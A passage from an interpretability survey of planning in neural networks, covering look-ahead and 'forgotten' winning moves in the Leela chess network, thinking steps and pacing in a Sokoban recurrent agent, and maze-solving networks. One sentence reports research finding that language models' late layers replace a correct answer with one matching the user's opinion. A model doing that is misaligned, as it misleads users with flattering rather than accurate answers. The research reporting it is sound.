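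Jenner expected the network to predict the mate correctly if the theme was narrow. He was less sure about a broad theme, such as all back-rank mates, but thought success was still plausible if the two outputs shared most of the network. Success would not be clear evidence of look-ahead, however, because a shared feature meaning "this attack is decisive" could carry over from choosing moves to predicting mates without any calculation.

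A stronger version would withhold a combination of familiar parts from both outputs. In the knight puzzle, the sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2 that can block on h6. Researchers could train a Leela-style network on games with every position removed where such a block refutes the sacrifice. They would keep positions where the sacrifice works and positions where a bishop can block a check that a rook is already giving. The training would then cover the sacrifice, the rook's check and the block, but not the block as a reason to avoid the sacrifice.

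The test positions would come in pairs that differ only in whether the bishop is present. When it is, a network that calculates should reject the sacrifice, because it can find the block two moves later, while a network that has to learn each exception should still play the sacrifice. A second network, trained on all the data, would show whether the positions are too hard. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with broader exclusions, such as all blocks that refute a rook mate and then all blocks that refute any mate. Plotting the results would measure how general the network's look-ahead is, which Jenner views as a matter of degree.

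Existing studies have used parts of this design. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed about 2.5 million positions from a dataset of about 528 million, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose moves without search. The removed positions had piece sets that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. On puzzles with such piece sets, the network found the whole solution 54.7% of the time, against 58.8% on ordinary puzzles, so it could solve tactics with sets of pieces it had not seen in training. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, however, it chose the best move only 2% of the time. Neither result shows whether the network calculates or recognises patterns, because removing unusual piece sets leaves most tactical patterns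 in the training data.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) makes positions unfamiliar in another way, by using few pawns, because much of what players recognise in a position is its pawn structure. This is meant to force language models to calculate. But such positions differ from ordinary ones in many respects, so a network could fail on them for reasons other than an inability to look ahead.

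Changing one piece at a time avoids much of that problem. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image and video generators to solve chess puzzles by marking a move on a picture of the board, then tested them on puzzles with a single piece altered. When the change left the best move the same, the video model kept its move 94.3% of the time. When the change made another move best, the model found it 38.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying the answer from the most similar training position. This rules out simple copying but not the patterns p.b. has in mind, because the training puzzles could have taught the model what each extra piece usually changes. To rule those out, researchers would have to remove the relevant exceptions from the training data and then test the model with one-piece changes.

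## Why Leela finds winning moves and then plays others

Leela's network sometimes favours a puzzle's winning move partway through its forward pass but then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found this by reading out a move after every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They argue that look-ahead finds the win in these puzzles but a learned preference for safe play overrides it.

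### Reading out a move after every layer

The logit lens is harder to apply to Leela than to most language models, because Leela rescales each square's vector after every attention layer and every feed-forward block. A vector taken from layer 6 has not gone through the later rescalings, so it is not in the form the policy head normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the full forward pass but set the outputs of all later attention layers and feed-forward blocks to zero, keeping the learned scaling factors. The policy head then produces the probabilities that would result if the later layers had added nothing.

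Other researchers train a small decoder for each layer instead. These decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

The policies from all the layers played each other in a tournament, each choosing its top move. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last one, layer 14, gives the network's actual output.

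| Read out after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 10, and then climbs by almost 1,200 points, 598 of them in the last layer. The low ratings in the middle may understate what those layers have computed, since a layer can hold information in a form that the policy head cannot use yet.

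Leela's late layers mostly reorder the moves rather than make the network more confident in an early ranking. The ranking in the middle layers has almost no correlation with the final ranking, while the spread of the probabilities stays about the same throughout. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice is the top move after layer 6, a losing queen check replaces it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12. The sacrifice returns to the top at layer 13 and ends with a probability of 87.6%.

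### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if a middle layer solves it and the final output does not. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probabilities of that move and four other queen moves.

| Queen move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
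| Captures on h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Captures on g3 | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Leela retreats the queen to c8 and is lost.

The network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 450 of the 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles. To study more of them, they applied the same filter as for their solved puzzles and also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones, so forgetting is common in positions of this kind. It also occurs in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

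Most of the forgotten solutions are forcing moves. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, 77.9% of the correct moves are captures and 76.9% are checks. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Because the filter makes sacrifices more common in this sample, the general set allows a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

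When Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the position after each move, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the policy head's choice in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. But the position after the correct move is easier to evaluate, because the player has already found the hard move. In the f1 puzzle, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and only 1.4% before it. Two other examples show similar jumps, from 20.0% to 99.5% and from 8.3% to 99.3%. Before the correct move is played in these puzzles, the network's evaluation does not reflect the win, even though a middle layer favoured the winning move. The late layers may suppress the evidence of the win for both heads, which share all 15 layers, or the network may never have established that the move wins.

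### Whether look-ahead found the solution

A middle layer can favour the right move for the wrong reason. Sandmann and colleagues observe that early layers tend to favour captures and that checks become prominent later. Most forgotten solutions are captures or checks, so a crude preference for such moves would pick the right move in some of these puzzles by luck, especially with so many layers to choose from. In the f1 puzzle, the winning capture already ranks first after layer 0, and a single layer is unlikely to have calculated a mate in two.

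In that puzzle, the change at layer 12 looks more like calculation. Up to layer 11, the probability is spread over several queen captures. At layer 12, the probability of the capture that works rises to 88.3%, and that of the capture on h2 falls from 23.3% to 3.3%. The head L12H12, which carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st move's, is also in this layer.

To check whether look-ahead was active, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Since Leela does not play the correct move in these, they measured how far each intervention lowered the probability that the move still had. The results resemble those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects:

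- Patching the square where the 3rd move lands has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Cutting the one connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together in 61.6% of the puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it lowers the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- Probes predict the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles.

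These tests show that look-ahead affects the correct move's score, but not that the middle layer needed it to rank that move first. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first after layer 13. They cut the look-ahead connection in L12H12 and the matching one in L13H3, a head that partly backs up L12H12, then read out the move after layer 13 again. The correct move dropped from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead cut each head's other connection with the most attention.

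So look-ahead was necessary for the middle-layer solution in a substantial minority of these puzzles. The true share could be much higher, because the information can reach the 1st move's square by other routes. But the experiment does not show how the correct move came to rank first in the rest, and it does not cover the more than half of forgotten puzzles where that move no longer ranks first by layer 13. The claim that Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore well supported for some forgotten puzzles and only plausible for others.

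Even so, finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. The tests for look-ahead give similar results in puzzles that Leela solves and puzzles that it gets wrong, so a researcher would also need to know what else contributes to each move's score, and how strongly. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where middle layers favour a correct answer and late layers replace it with one that matches false examples in the prompt or the user's opinion.

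### Steering against safe play

To find out what the late layers change, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. Each term scores one property of a position, such as the safety of the player's king. For each layer, they computed how much its policy would change that score on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is the Stockfish term, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2.

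Early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers more strongly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift fits the change from sacrifices to quiet moves, but it could be a side effect of something else.

Sandmann and colleagues used steering to test whether the preference for safety causes the errors. For each Stockfish term, they computed the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the network's final preference for that term, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then pushed the activations along this direction or against it. The best result came from making the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, using a push at layer 13 that was half as long as the average activation vector. The solve rate on the general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the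 strength that worked best on the whole set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting.

A push in a random direction had much less effect, so the improvement depends on the direction of the push. All four safety-related terms also worked best when pushed towards less caution. This is good evidence that a bias towards safe moves contributes to the errors.

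This result is weaker evidence that the tilt overrides a solution the network has already found, because the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to override. A network pushed towards riskier moves will play more sacrifices whether or not it has calculated them, and sacrifices are the right move in puzzles unusually often. The location of the change is better evidence for an override. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the attention part of the last layer, so the final feed-forward block removes it. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how that block represents safety, or whether its representation is anything like Stockfish's.

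In one position, another Leela network, BT4, ranks a mate in one as its second choice. Lin and colleagues traced this partly to features for the defence of White's own pieces. It may be a similar error, but this is only one position.

### Why the training target does not explain the error

Leela learns to match the visit counts of a search. To test whether this search favoured the quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran it with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would almost always have favoured the solution. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy after layer 13 is closer to that target than the final output is, as measured by the training loss.

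The error can still come from training. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all the training positions, and these positions were probably not among them. An adjustment towards safety in the late layers can help in most positions and do harm in a few rare ones. The layer that discards these solutions also adds about 600 rating points, and on solved puzzles it helps the search find the right move with fewer visits. A network that plays without search can't correct the error, but the full engine recovers forgotten solutions if it searches enough, although it needs more visits than it would with the policy from layer 13.

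### Fine-tuning on games played without search

Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct such errors by training. They conjectured that a network would rank suppressed winning moves first again if it learned from the results of games it played against itself without search. They used BT4, a larger network than the one Sandmann and colleagues studied, so they did not test the same forgotten puzzles.

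In their method, the network plays against itself and draws each move from the probabilities of a single forward pass. The value head then judges whether the move turned out better or worse than expected:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The value v is the expected score of the player to move, counting a draw as half a point. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the formula subtracts v(s′) from 1. Training makes moves with a positive A more likely and moves with a negative A less likely. The values from the f1 puzzle illustrate this, although they come from the other network. The expected score is about 0.03 before the move and almost 1 after the winning capture, so A is about +0.97. For the retreat to c8, A is about −0.02. The correction is therefore very strong, but it happens only if the network plays the capture, which at 5.8% would be about once in 17 attempts.

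Self-play can quickly drive the probabilities of alternative moves towards zero, after which the network never tries them again. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty that grows without limit as the network's probability for a move the original BT4 considered promising approaches zero. They compared this penalty with other methods, including the usual bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves. Each run used 2,000 training steps and about two million positions.

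| Fine-tuning of BT4 | 100,000 puzzles | Mates in four | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 77.2% | – |
| Self-play alone | 94.1% | 79.2% | +10 |
| Self-play with a bonus for spreading probability | 94.9% | 81.6% | −6 |
| Self-play with a penalty for dropping BT4's moves | 94.9% | 81.4% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only, no self-play | 96.8% | – | −258 |

The tactical gains are clearer than the differences in self-play ratings, which are small. Those differences are also uncertain, because each rating has a margin of error of about 8 points and comes from a single training run.

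Most of BT4's errors are near misses. In the 100,000 puzzles, it chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of these the solution was its second choice. Self-play with the penalty corrected 1,595 of them. How often it succeeded depended on how much probability BT4 had originally given the solution:

| BT4's probability for the solution | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
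| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

This is expected, because the method can only reinforce moves the network tries. For the same reason, it would probably not raise a winning move ranked as low as the one in the f1 puzzle, which ended up fourth with 5.8%.

The near misses fit the conjecture that late layers push winning moves just below first place, but they would look the same if BT4 had rated two moves about equally from the start. Miłosz and colleagues measured the final output, so their results do not show whether a middle layer had favoured the solution.

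The version trained only on puzzle solutions improved on puzzles but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original BT4 and won 169. Steering Leela away from caution could also weaken its play in full games, so the higher solve rate on puzzles does not show that the steered network would play better chess.

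## Why extra thinking steps help a Sokoban network

The DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, solves more levels if researchers make it wait for a few steps before its first move, which gives it longer to compute. Without a forced wait, it often walks in a circle at the start of a level, apparently for the same benefit. Researchers cannot give Leela's network longer to compute on a puzzle it fails unless they add a search.

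### Sokoban and the DRC

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and floor. In the levels used here, the grid is 10 × 10 with a wall around the edge, and the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square in that direction is free.

The player cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A box pushed into a corner without a target, for example, is stuck there. Other mistakes show up only later, such as putting a box on the nearest target when it blocks the only way to another. The player may therefore need to work out most of the solution before the first push. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

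The main network in these studies is the DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per action:

1. Two convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into 32 numbers for each square.
2. Three recurrent layers, called ConvLSTMs, each update a hidden state that also has 32 numbers per square. Each layer combines the encoded board, the output of the layer before it and its own earlier state. Its filters cover 3 × 3 squares, so information mostly spreads between neighbours.
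3. The network runs these three layers three times, feeding the last layer's output back into the first. Each run is a "tick", and three ticks give nine layers of computation in sequence.
4. A small final network turns the result into probabilities for the four moves and a prediction of future reward.

The hidden state carries over from each step to the next. A pooling operation also sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so distant squares can affect each other quickly. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 1/85 as many as the Leela network in the look-ahead studies.

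Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. The network received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step, so solving a four-box level in 30 steps gave 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Training made actions more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted. This is model-free reinforcement learning, so the network had no simulator for trying out moves, and no search ran during training or play. Unlike Leela, whose training targets came from a search, the DRC had to develop any planning through trial and error.

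### Planning inferred from behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They argued that researchers could recognise planning by its effects, so they tested whether the agent could cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time. They did not examine the network's internal workings.

After a billion training steps, the DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 84% for I2A, an earlier agent that simulates moves with a learned model of the game. It also learned faster, solving 80% after 20 million steps, while the other two solved 14% and 21%. When the number of boxes rose from the four used in training to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.

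Guez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 levels to test learning from limited data. The DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per step.

These results are weak evidence of planning, because good heuristics would also work on new levels. Giving the networks extra time to compute is a more informative test. When Guez and colleagues made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, which did not keep a separate state for each square, did not improve. The board does not change during the wait, so the gain must come from further computation on the same information.

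The way Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels probably makes this gain easier to see. They kept only levels that a DRC(1,1) failed in ten attempts with its hidden state reset at every step. The set is therefore weighted towards levels where carrying computation over from one step to the next helps, much as the filtered chess puzzles are weighted towards positions where look-ahead helps. The trained DRC(3,3) already solves about 99% of unfiltered levels, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

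### What six thinking steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own network. They use the term "thinking step" for a step in which the network receives the same observation again and its action has no effect on the game. Six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The table compares the result on each level with and without the six steps.

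| Result on medium levels | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, faster with thinking steps | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, equally fast | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, slower with thinking steps | 5.26% |
| Not solved either time | 16.50% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, attribute the 4.7% gain to feeding the network the first observation ten times, but the figure appears to come from the six-step experiment. The six-step figures in the table give a net gain of 4.64 points, whereas Guez and colleagues reported a gain of about 5% for ten steps, the most they tested. The exact number matters little to the conclusion that extra steps help. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,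 found that a separately trained DRC also solved more medium and hard levels with one to five thinking steps.

Thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues computed the shortest solution to each level and found that levels the network needed more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer solutions.

The extra time also prevents some hasty pushes. When the network fails a level without thinking steps but solves it with six, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early in the failed attempt. In one example, the network without thinking steps first moves box C one square to the right, then blocks the way for box B while trying to push box A to its target. With six thinking steps, it puts A on its target first, which leaves room for B and then C.

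Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the network's plan from its hidden state, to test whether thinking steps do more than delay the same moves. For each square, the probe predicts which way a box will next move from there. During the thinking steps, the decoded plan became longer and matched the agent's later moves better. The directions in the hidden state that the probe reads also affect what the agent does, so the network probably uses the plan that improved.

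Extra thinking steps can also hurt performance. The network solves 2.23% of levels only without them. In another case, the network still solves the level after thinking but places the boxes in an order that makes it walk back unnecessarily. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the overall success rate drops slightly.

### Walking in circles

The DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Pacing leaves the board unchanged, but each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. A six-step circle therefore adds 0.6 in penalties and reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%. Pacing can increase the total discounted reward only if it makes a solution considerably more likely or much shorter.

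Taufeeque and colleagues argue that moving in circles helps the network because it gives the network time to improve its plan before a push it cannot undo. They recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when the plan is least developed and the most boxes are still at risk.

They also compared steps inside circles with steps at the same point in other levels. F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how well the decoded plan matches the agent's later moves.

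| On hard levels | In circles | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while the agent paces. This is not good evidence that pacing itself helps, because the comparison matched steps by time but not by plan quality, and a plan that starts at 51 has more room to improve than one that starts at 68.

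Experiments that changed the agent's behaviour give better evidence:

- **Waiting first.** Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the circles in the agent's first five steps. If the circles were just navigation errors, a pause beforehand should not have made most of them unnecessary.
- **Waiting instead.** Just as the agent was about to walk a circle of N steps, Taufeeque and colleagues made it take N thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution on the training levels. In these levels, the circle seems to have contributed time and little else.
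- **Cheaper waiting.** The original network had no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could wait at a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1, while a move still cost 0.1. The cheaper it was to wait, the more often the agents did so, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant.

These experiments are strong evidence that training rewarded most of the pacing because it gives the network more computation. Some circles remained in each experiment and may be accidental.

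Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, but the network may not represent a decision to wait. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was moving in a circle, and it reached an F1 of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The network could have learned to pace in certain situations without any clear internal signal that it was pacing.

The benefit of forced thinking appeared within the first 70 million steps of training and grew a little until about 200 million. After that, it stayed about the same on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network was getting better at taking extra time when it helped on medium levels, so forced thinking added less.

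An agent can also improve its plan during useful moves, such as walking towards a distant box. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carried a hidden state between steps with agents that did not. Both used about the same computation per step. The agents with a hidden state performed best with two to four layers. Those without one performed worse and, with the largest budget, were still improving at 16 layers.

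Anokhin and colleagues also decoded the planned moves of two recurrent agents. The four-layer agent's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps and performed almost as well overall. This fits the idea that a shallow network can spread its planning over several moves. It would also explain why a network without a hidden state needs more layers, since it has to compute its plan from scratch at every step.

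### Levels that extra time does not solve

If the DRC used its thinking steps to run a conventional search, it should need more of them on levels that require more searching. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly picks the most promising position found so far and generates the positions one move away. The number of positions A* processes this way, called expanded nodes, measures how much searching a level requires.

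The number of thinking steps the DRC needed did not correlate with the number of nodes A* expanded, apart from a weak relationship towards the end of the range. The DRC therefore probably doesn't work like this version of A*, which evaluates positions by the distance from each box to its nearest target. A search with a better way of evaluating positions might expand few nodes on a level where A* expands many, so the result does not rule out search in general.

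Larger levels test whether the network's method works beyond the boards it trained on. The recurrent layers can process a grid of any size, but the final part of the network accepts only 10 × 10 grids. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with simple probes that read the next action from the recurrent layers. The probes matched the original's actions 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

With the new output, the DRC solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. The largest were three to four times the area of its training levels. It also solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The levels came from collections made for human players. The results show that the method can work on larger boards, but not how much size alone reduces its success, because the larger levels may have been harder in other ways and the replacement output may have caused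 some failures.

Extra thinking steps helped only a little on these levels, and in most collections the gains stopped after two to four steps. However, one level needed 128 steps, and the network solved another with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

To isolate the effect of length, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels in which the agent has to push boxes along a winding corridor. The route is obvious but long. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

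In a later experiment, published in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues identified weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next. When they multiplied these weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. The original network's method could therefore handle longer paths. It seems to have failed on them because its signals were too weak to keep the paths stable, not simply because it ran out of time.

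### Maze networks that run for thousands of iterations

Researchers have taken the idea of extra computation much further with mazes. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) observed that a person who can solve small mazes can solve larger ones by spending more time, and tested whether recurrent networks can do the same. Each network applies one block of layers repeatedly to a picture of a maze and then marks the whole route. Unlike the DRC, it learns from correct solutions and does not have to act while it computes.

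Early versions could go from 9 × 9 mazes in training to 13 × 13 but got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this "overthinking" and reduced it with two changes:

- **Recall.** The network receives the original maze again at every iteration, so it cannot lose the problem as errors build up in its hidden state.
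- **Progressive training.** The network runs for a random number of iterations, and training then teaches it to improve the resulting partial solution. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration.

With recall and progressive training, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without progressive training they solved 83%, and without recall they failed completely at this size. Given more iterations, the networks with both changes also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes.

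The DRC already has a form of recall, since every layer receives the encoded board at every tick. This may help explain why its success rate drops only slightly after 16 thinking steps. But its training never included long runs of steps on an unchanged board, so during them its hidden state may drift to values it didn't reach in training.

Solving larger mazes does not prove that a network has learned a general method. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a trained network from Bansal and colleagues on other kinds of maze. With 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, as long as the mazes otherwise resembled its training data. But the start was always at a dead end in training, and when it could have several exits, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. More iterations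 did not fix this.

The network failed more badly on mazes with loops. The training mazes had none, so only one route connected any two points. Accuracy fell rapidly once the test mazes contained loops, and running the network for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

The network's errors suggest that it learned something close to dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off dead ends one after another until only the route from start to finish remains. This method works in any maze without loops, but it leaves loops in the answer because they have no dead ends. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, and the outputs matched in 98.8% of them, including many wrong answers. But the network often fails when the start has several exits, where dead-end filling still works, so it has learned only an approximation of the method.

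The comparison with mazes limits what the thinking-step experiments can show about the DRC, because a network can use extra time well and still rely on a procedure that fails when the problem changes in a way its training did not cover. More varied training does not necessarily solve this. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes that included some loops, overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks became worse at extending their method to larger mazes.

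## How the Sokoban network builds, revises and selects a plan

The DRC stores its plan in its hidden state as a map of arrows, which give the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square, if it ever will. The network extends these arrows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, removes those that run into walls, and keeps the stronger of two conflicting routes. Researchers found the arrows with probes, then worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Researchers disagree about whether the procedure is search.

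### Reading the plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with a guess about what a network that plans in Sokoban would represent. A push affects only neighbouring squares, so they expected the network to store its plan square by square. They gave every square two labels:

- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.
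- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right, the box's current square and the square to its right both get the box label "right". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can fill them in only after it has finished the level.

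For this study, the team separately trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 boards. It solves 97.3% of new levels. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a square's label from only the 32 numbers the layer stores for that square. In the second layer, the probe's F1 score was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four box directions. A probe given only what was on the square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

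Giving the probes a 3 × 3 patch of squares hardly helped the one reading the hidden state, whose score rose to between 0.93 and 0.94. The score of the probe reading the board rose to about 0.4. The hidden state at a single square therefore already contains most of what the probe can find about that square's future, and most of this information is not visible on the squares around it.

A network could also store a plan as a numbered list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many parameters. The DRC therefore does not seem to keep such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. A map of arrows contains less information than a list, because it doesn't give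 the order in which the agent will move the boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe of the same kind to follow the plan during thinking steps, but theirs combines the numbers from all three layers. On hard levels, it reached an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 for box directions. Fifty steps before a box moved, the probe already predicted the right direction in at least 90% of cases. Most solutions to the training levels take no more than fifty steps. The results exclude the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming and the probe would do worse.

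### Changing the plan

If the DRC uses the arrows, changing them should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues tested this on 400 levels made from their own designs. In half of them, the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes. In the other half, it can push a box to a target along a short or a long route. When the arrows are left unchanged, the agent takes the short option.

To make the agent take the long route, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state at every square of the short route. They also added an arrow pointing along the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

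| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked much better than random ones of about the same size, but the random ones also made the agent take the long path quite often. Disturbing a network can easily make it choose a worse route, so a better test is whether an added arrow can make the agent solve a level it normally fails.

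This test used levels with a corridor. A box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without thinking steps, the agent did this in all 200 levels. Adding an arrow in the second layer to mark the agent's own path into the corridor was often enough to make the agent push the near box out of the way and solve the level.

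Extra thinking steps have the same effect, and longer corridors need more of them. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten and three when it was fourteen. In the decoded plans, the agent's path grows back from the far end of the corridor, and its first push changes once that path reaches the entrance, which suggests why longer corridors need more steps.

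Taufeeque and colleagues made their 2024 interventions on ordinary hard levels, where there is no convenient pair of routes. They changed the hidden state h only as far as necessary to raise the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here p is the probe's vector for the direction. If the score h·p is already above α, nothing changes. The intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

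Changing a box's arrow changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, following the new arrow would have trapped a box against a wall, which the network tended to avoid. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own arrows worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any of the three directions counted. The box arrows therefore seem to guide most of the agent's behaviour.

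Once the researchers stopped imposing a bad arrow, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The DRC keeps revising its plan as it plays, so changing one square for one step leaves it with contradictory information on the neighbouring squares.

### When planning appears in training

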